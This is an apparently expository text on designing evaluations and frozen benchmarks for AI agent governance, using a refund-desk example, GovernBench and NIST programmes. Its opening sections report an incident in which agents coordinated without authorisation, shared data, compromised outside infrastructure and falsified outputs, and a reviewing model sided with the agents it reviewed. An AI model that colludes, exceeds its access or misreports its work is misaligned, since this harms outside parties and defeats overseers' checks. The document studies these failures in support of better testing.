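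The agents were not independent either. Many joined the attack because others had already made progress and asked for help. Like repeated runs of one case, the 700 attackers provide much less information than 700 separate observations. For estimating how often such groups form, they are close to a single observation. It would be better to count how many large evaluations produced unauthorised groups and how many did not.

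To begin measuring how often agents communicate without authorisation, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning records from a training run that contributed to the research model. The rate of such communication stayed roughly constant during the run, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These rates are based on a known total, the number of records examined, but they cover only one training run and depend on how well the review method recognises unauthorised messages. The review can show a trend within that run, but not how often customers' agents would behave this way.

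### From incident records to new cases

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the scaffold and system prompt from one of its products. The evaluation works well for checking whether the same problem has returned. But a model could learn to behave well in ExploitGym and still form an unauthorised group while doing office work.

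Developers can build cases that generalise by describing the incident's conditions rather than its specific events. The agents had tasks they could not complete, a shared resource that allowed messages, many peers with similar problems, and outside data that seemed useful. A refund desk could have the same conditions without any hacking. Suppose a shop runs 40 copies of the payments agent, each handling a separate dispute, and all can write in one notes field meant for delivery instructions. In some disputes the warehouse record is missing, so the agent should pass the case to a person. The scoring rule checks whether agents use the field to exchange customers' data or approve each other's refunds.

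Four versions of this case would help separate the causes.

| | Agents can write notes | Agents cannot write notes |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes solvable | Tests for coordination without pressure | Baseline |
| Some disputes impossible | Reproduces both conditions | Tests for other ways of cheating |

If the agents break the rules only when both conditions are present, fixing either one might prevent the problem. Each group of 40 agents counts as one observation because its members influence each other. With ten groups for each of the four versions, the developers would run 1,600 agents but have only 40 observations.

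Other cases should change the setting, the shared resource and the temptation. Hospital agents might share a calendar, or research agents a log file, and the useful data could belong to another department instead of another company. The scoring rule should cover any unauthorised cooperation, since a rule limited to attacks on outsiders would miss milder forms. Some of these variants should be held out. It would also help to have some cases written by people who know the list of conditions but have not read about the incident, because those cases are less likely to resemble it.

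Cases from one incident should not dominate the benchmark. If 20 of the refund desk's 30 cases were versions of the July 2026 incident, the developers would have closed one gap in coverage but opened several others. They can use the frame to choose the remaining cases, including combinations that have not yet caused a known incident. OpenAI similarly plans evaluations for more kinds of failure and audits that search for unfamiliar ones. Developers can also draw ordinary runs at random from their logs. This helps because a collection of incidents contains only failures that someone noticed, so it has the same selection bias as a test set made of successful attacks.

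Good incident records make test cases easier to write. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including the models, the conditions, the active safeguards and whether copies of a model colluded. Case writers need much the same information. METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances and which training caused the behaviour. Its own investigation of the July incident covered neither question, so case writers have to vary the conditions themselves to learn which ones mattered.

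The records can also be wrong. METR had too many long transcripts to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained outputs that agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were only small tests. A person should therefore check the original messages before basing a case or its answer key on a summary.

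Later models will probably train on the published reports of the incident, which could contaminate the benchmark. A case that uses the same benchmark, company and message board as the incident might then test whether a model recognises it. Running each case as both a close retelling and a version in an unfamiliar setting would help detect this. If a model behaves well only in the retelling, the result probably reflects recognition.

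## GovernBench and frozen tests for governance claims

Once a test case is public, developers can tune their systems to it. The risk is greater when the same people write the rules for agents, the software that enforces those rules and the test cases. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a program that allows, blocks or escalates the actions agents propose, and GovernBench, a benchmark for it. The program was right on 98.9% of GovernBench's 60,000 generated cases. On 150 separate cases labelled by humans, it was right on 80%, and a language model did better.

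### Sixty thousand generated cases

VeriWeave Govern sits between agents and their tools. At the refund desk, the payments agent would only propose a refund, and VeriWeave would look up the rules that match it. If any of them prohibits the refund, VeriWeave blocks it, even if other rules permit it. Otherwise, it escalates to a person if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or untrustworthy, or if no rule matches. In all other cases, it allows the refund. A language model may propose actions but has no role in deciding whether to allow them.

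A program generated GovernBench's cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds, in five fields including healthcare and financial services. A set of rules, called the oracle, labels every case with the right answer. Some cases contain attacks from seven families, including outdated evidence, forged signatures and floods of weak documents. An attack succeeds if the system allows an action that the oracle would block or escalate.

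The table compares VeriWeave with two standard ways of granting permissions and with versions of VeriWeave that each lack one control. The last column gives the nearest multiple of one seventh, because there are seven attack families.

| System | Accuracy | Successful attacks | Nearest seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 58.64% | 71.42% | 5/7 = 71.43% |
| Permissions by attributes of the request | 49.47% | 85.69% | 6/7 = 85.71% |
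| VeriWeave | 98.88% | 0% | 0 |
| VeriWeave without the evidence check | 71.27% | 57.15% | 4/7 = 57.14% |
| VeriWeave without the rule for unknown actions | 86.04% | 14.27% | 1/7 = 14.29% |
| VeriWeave without the contradiction check | 98.80% | 0.67% | 0 |

### An oracle with the same logic

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle encodes the same evidence and review rules that VeriWeave enforces. GovernBench is therefore a conformance test, which shows how faithfully a program follows the rules its developers chose. It can catch programming errors, such as one that lets a permissive rule override a prohibition, but it cannot show that the rules are right. Suppose the refund desk's developers count the 30 days from the order, but the shop's policy is to count from delivery. If they make the same mistake in the checkpoint and the oracle, the checkpoint gets a perfect score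 while denying refunds to customers who are owed them.

The shared logic also biases the comparison against the two permission systems. They cannot represent missing evidence or human review, so they were bound to fail many cases that depend on either.

Other governance benchmarks are built in similar ways. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, also introduce a governance layer and its benchmark in the same paper. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests judgements about whether the evidence behind an agent's decision is sufficient, labels the evidence according to how each case was generated. Such labels are consistent and take little effort to produce, but someone outside the project needs to check that they match other people's judgements.

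### Few designs behind many cases

The paper does not give the number of templates behind the 60,000 cases, but its results suggest that there are few. Four of the attack success rates in the table are within 0.02 percentage points of a multiple of one seventh. The natural explanation is that the seven families are equally common and nearly all attacks in a family have the same outcome. For example, removing the evidence check seems to let through the attacks from four families but not those from the other three. If so, the thousands of attacked cases provide only about as much information as seven cases would.

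Mohsenzadegan and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the 30 seeds, to avoid treating 60,000 cases as independent draws from real use. However, the generator apparently produces almost the same mix of cases with each seed, adding hardly any new kinds. The interval for permissions by attributes runs from 49.45% to 49.48%, which implies that the number of correct answers per 2,000 cases had a standard deviation of about one between seeds. If each seed were a random draw of 2,000 independent cases, the standard deviation would be about 22. To learn how VeriWeave handles unfamiliar attacks, researchers would need new families, preferably from someone who has not seen its code.

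### What the human labels changed

The other 150 cases concern European Union and Austrian law, with 50 each on public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. The researchers gave them provisional labels, then ran every system and froze the predictions before two annotators finished labelling the cases. The annotators worked separately and saw neither the provisional labels nor the predictions. They agreed on all 150 cases, labelling 80 as allow, 20 as escalate and 50 as block.

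They differed from the provisional labels on 30 cases, which the researchers had marked for escalation but both annotators would allow. These 30 cases were VeriWeave's only errors, so VeriWeave must have matched every provisional label. The same is true of OPA and Cedar, two established policy engines that ran versions of the same rules. The next table compares them with Gemma 4 31B, a language model. The first column of results is calculated from the published errors and p-value.

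| System | Matches provisional labels | Matches human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar (each) | 150 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 118 of 150 | 146 of 150 |

VeriWeave would have beaten Gemma by 21 percentage points on the researchers' own labels, but it lost by 17 on the human labels. Freezing the predictions prevented anyone from adjusting VeriWeave's rules after seeing the human labels, and the researchers published the unfavourable result. But freezing could not remove the logic shared by the rules and the provisional labels, because the same team had already written both, and it took outside labels to reveal that overlap.

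None of the four systems in the table allowed an action that the annotators would have stopped. However, that mistake was possible in only 70 of the 150 cases, and a checkpoint that escalated every case would also avoid it while matching only 20 human labels. In three of its four errors, Gemma escalated an action that the annotators would have blocked, so a person could still have stopped the action.

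Perfect agreement between annotators is unusual. The legal cases may have been clear, since the annotators received the facts, the state of the evidence and summaries of the law. If so, we can learn little from the results about borderline decisions. Gemma's 97% is not good evidence that a language model should have the final say, because Gemma also read the facts and summaries, while VeriWeave applied deliberately cautious rules.

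### Choosing the best of twenty

Developers usually try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best, which inflates its score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 20 variants of the refund desk each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is scored on 30 independent cases. The standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/30}$, or 9.1 percentage points. The expected best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant is expected to score

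$$50\%+1.87\times9.1\%\approx67\%$$

On 30 new cases, the top-scoring variant's expected score is 50% again. If all 20 variants are tested on the same 30 cases, the effect is smaller because an easy or hard set shifts all their scores in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the expected top score is about 62%.

*A governance benchmark that publishes its own resolution limit*, a self-published web page, retracted its largest published result in July 2026. The result was a gain of 34.84 points credited to a rule-based gate, which had overfitted to the questions used to test it. In a clean run, the gate acted on only 6 of 193 questions instead of 31, and the new estimate was −20 points, with an interval from −65 to +25. Six questions are too few to show that the gate does harm, but the new estimate does not support the claimed gain.

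A held-out set prevents this inflation because the developers choose the best variant using one set of cases and measure it on another. This works only while their choices do not depend on the second set.

### How a held-out set leaks

Every score from a held-out set reveals something about the set. In an extreme case, a team can see 30 cases but not their labels, which are either "allow" or "block", and can submit answers as often as it likes. It submits any set of answers, then changes one answer at a time and sees whether the score rises or falls. After at most 31 submissions, it knows every label. Most developers leak information more slowly and unintentionally, by testing each change on the held-out set and keeping those that help. After 20 such tests, they are again choosing the best of 20.

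In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which lets analysts use held-out data only through a program. The analysts submit a result from their development set, and the program compares it with the result on the held-out data. If the gap is within a threshold that includes some random noise, the program returns only the development result, so the analysts learn almost nothing about the held-out data. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analysts need new held-out data.

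For example, if a desk scores 80% in development and 77% on the held-out set, the method would report 80%. If the desk scored only 60% on the held-out set, the method might report 62%, and the developers would know that they had overfitted. The method suits large data sets. With only 30 cases, each case is worth 3.3 points, and enough noise to hide the influence of one case would also hide most of the differences that developers care about, so they are better off using a small held-out set once.

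### Matching the held-out set to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommended matching the held-out set to the breadth of the claim. New cases from a familiar source are enough for a narrow claim, but a broad claim requires holding out whole kinds of task. Huang and Shen (2026) cite the paper in *ParEvalLayer* for its concern with overfitting, cost and reproducibility.

| Claim about the desk | What the developers hold out |
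|---|---|
| It handles this shop's disputes | Disputes from the same shop |
| It handles refunds at other shops | Shops with different policies |
| It is good at customer service | Other jobs, such as changing bookings |
| It works with other companies' agents | Agents by other teams, as in Melting Pot |

By this standard, a 31st seed of GovernBench would support only the narrowest kind of claim, one about cases from the same generator. The 150 human-labelled cases support a slightly broader claim, but the same team wrote them.

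### A frozen test in nine steps

The refund desk's developers could set up a frozen test in the following order.

1. Write the claim. "The desk makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1% of this shop's disputes" names an event, a rate and a population. The developers also record the exact versions of the agents, models and checkpoint.
2. Define the range of cases. They list the kinds of dispute and how common each one is. The list should include failures that no single action reveals, such as two agents splitting a £900 refund into nine refunds of £100, each below the limit for human review. GovernBench judges one proposed action at a time, so it cannot detect this.
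3. Split the cases by author, source and template. All versions of one story go on the same side of the split. Someone who has not seen the checkpoint's code writes the held-out cases and labels them from the shop's written policy.
4. Fix the scoring and the pass mark. This includes the number of runs, the LLM judge and its prompt, and the treatment of crashes.
5. Seal the cases and publish a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can later check that the developers used the original cases and labels. If the file contains only 30 allow-or-block labels, a computer could hash all of the roughly one billion possibilities and find the match, so the developers should add a long random string to it.
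6. Limit access and log it. The log records every person who opens the cases and every run, including abandoned ones. VeriWeave's audit log makes each entry's hash depend on the one before, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. An outsider should therefore keep a copy of the latest hash.
7. Test once. A desk that the developers repair in response to its failures needs new cases.
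8. Publish the failures, including earlier attempts at the test. A pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.
9. Retire the cases after a set date or number of uses, and replace them.

Besides pass and fail, the pass mark needs to allow for an inconclusive result. Huang and Shen include this in a rule for comparing two agent systems before a benchmark run is complete. The evaluator decides in advance how large an improvement must be and how many tasks to include from each group. For example, in a set of 100 tasks with groups of 50, 30 and 20, a decision after 20 tasks requires at least 10, 6 and 4 tasks from those groups. The rule then gives one of four results: accept the new system, reject it, run more tasks or abstain.

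They tested the rule on published results, as if each run had stopped early. When they asked only which system scored higher, 15–25% of the tasks were enough on three benchmarks, including τ-bench. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on the related SWE-bench Lite, too many comparisons remained undecided even at 95%. They checked each decision against the full benchmark, so the result does not show whether either decision would hold in real use.

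### What zero violations can prove

Safety claims often rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent cases, no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
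|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

So a desk with a clean record on 30 cases could still make an unauthorised refund in almost one dispute in ten. (The 11% given for 30 runs without collusion is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval.) The row for 70 cases applies to the human-labelled cases that VeriWeave should have stopped. The row for seven does not apply to GovernBench's attack families, because they are not a random sample of possible attacks.

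To support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, the developers need 299 cases without a violation. If they decide in advance to tolerate one violation, they need 473. The test is hard to pass even when the claim is true. A desk with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a violation, and at 0.1% the chance is 74%. Developers may therefore be tempted to try again, which weakens the test. If five versions with a true rate of 1% each took a fresh test of 299 cases, the chance that at least one would have no violations is 22%.

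These bounds assume that the cases are independent draws from the situations the claim is about. If 300 cases are versions of ten stories, and all versions of a story have the same outcome, a clean record leaves an upper bound of 26%. The bounds also assume that the scoring catches every violation. If it catches only 80%, the developers need 373 clean cases instead of 299. A bound based on ordinary disputes does not apply to customers who are trying to cheat, because they look for cases in which the desk fails.

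### Hidden tests in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a programme of hidden tests, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models to run in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. In its *FAQs*, NIST says that the initial tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and that people should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the three tasks measures how agents interact.

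A hidden safety test, DualChem, followed in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with a NIST centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale keeps the questions unpublished because models overfit to widely distributed tests. It has tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%.

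Even when test questions are kept off the internet, a model's developer receives them if the model runs on the developer's servers. Evaluators can ask the developer to promise not to store the questions, or they can run the model in a closed environment, as NIST does. Multi-agent tests are harder to keep private because agents may include parts of a case in a web search or a message to an outside service.

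### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on benchmark evaluation, most of it voluntary. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, so that the definition limits what they can later claim. It also advises them to read the test items, use varied ones, keep questions or answers private, and compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample.

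The document does not cover tests of agents, the construction of new benchmarks or the interpretation of results, which are the main concerns of someone building a small multi-agent test. It does say that many of its practices apply to agents, and it refers readers to Zhu and colleagues' checklist and Rabanser and colleagues' study of consistency. It also mentions one firmer requirement in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

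NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers agents more directly. It applies to both language models and agent systems, with sections on setting objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international network's July document still links to the draft.

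A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It illustrates the statistical methods with 22 models on three benchmarks. For GovernBench, a narrow interval around 98.9% applies only to cases from the benchmark's own generator, not to another company's cases.

People who write their own tests may get more from AI 200-2, a draft that NIST (2026) published on 4 August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, with agent systems included. NIST has since turned to how much AI helps people carry out tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a further draft from 24 November until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

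### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A hidden test is harder to overfit but also harder to correct. Outsiders found faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read them, along with the answer keys and the traces. If those tasks had been secret, capable agents would have kept failing them and few people would have known why. Secrecy also hides shared logic like that found in GovernBench.

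Publishing part of the material is a workable compromise. In its late 2025 guidance on how agents cheat in evaluations, NIST recommends sharing transcripts where possible, or sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. Public logs from SWE-bench let outsiders measure how much a loophole in the tasks affected its leaderboard. Evaluators who cannot share transcripts can still publish their settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

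A small sample provides only limited reassurance. Suppose an outsider checks 10 randomly chosen cases from a sealed set of 60 and finds no faults. At 95% confidence, up to 14 of the 60 could still be faulty. A better check is for one or two independent reviewers to read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement, before the test and without seeing any system's results. Once the developers retire the cases, they can publish them all for anyone to check against the hash.

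### Frozen tests grow old

A frozen test gives every system the same cases, but the rules behind those cases can change. The legal cases in the VeriWeave study follow the law as it stood on 17 August 2026, and some concern duties that apply only from 2 December 2027. The researchers therefore recorded an evaluation date for each case, and a shop could do the same for cases about its refund policy. Without a date, a refund desk that correctly followed a new 45-day rule would fail a case written under the old 30-day rule.

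Attacks become outdated faster than policies do, since saved attacks often fail on a new model, as they did in Security Arena. Developers can keep the frozen test for a stated claim, run a fresh search for attacks, and report the two results separately.

If someone finds a faulty case after the test, the benchmark's developers should publish the original scores, correct or remove the case for every system, and publish the new scores under a new version number. Removing the case only for the system whose team complained would be unfair, and changing it silently would defeat the purpose of freezing the test.

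When the whole set is replaced, the new cases may be harder or easier than the old ones. Running several old desks on both sets helps measure the difference. A single old desk would be less informative, because it may happen to be bad at the kinds of dispute the new authors chose.
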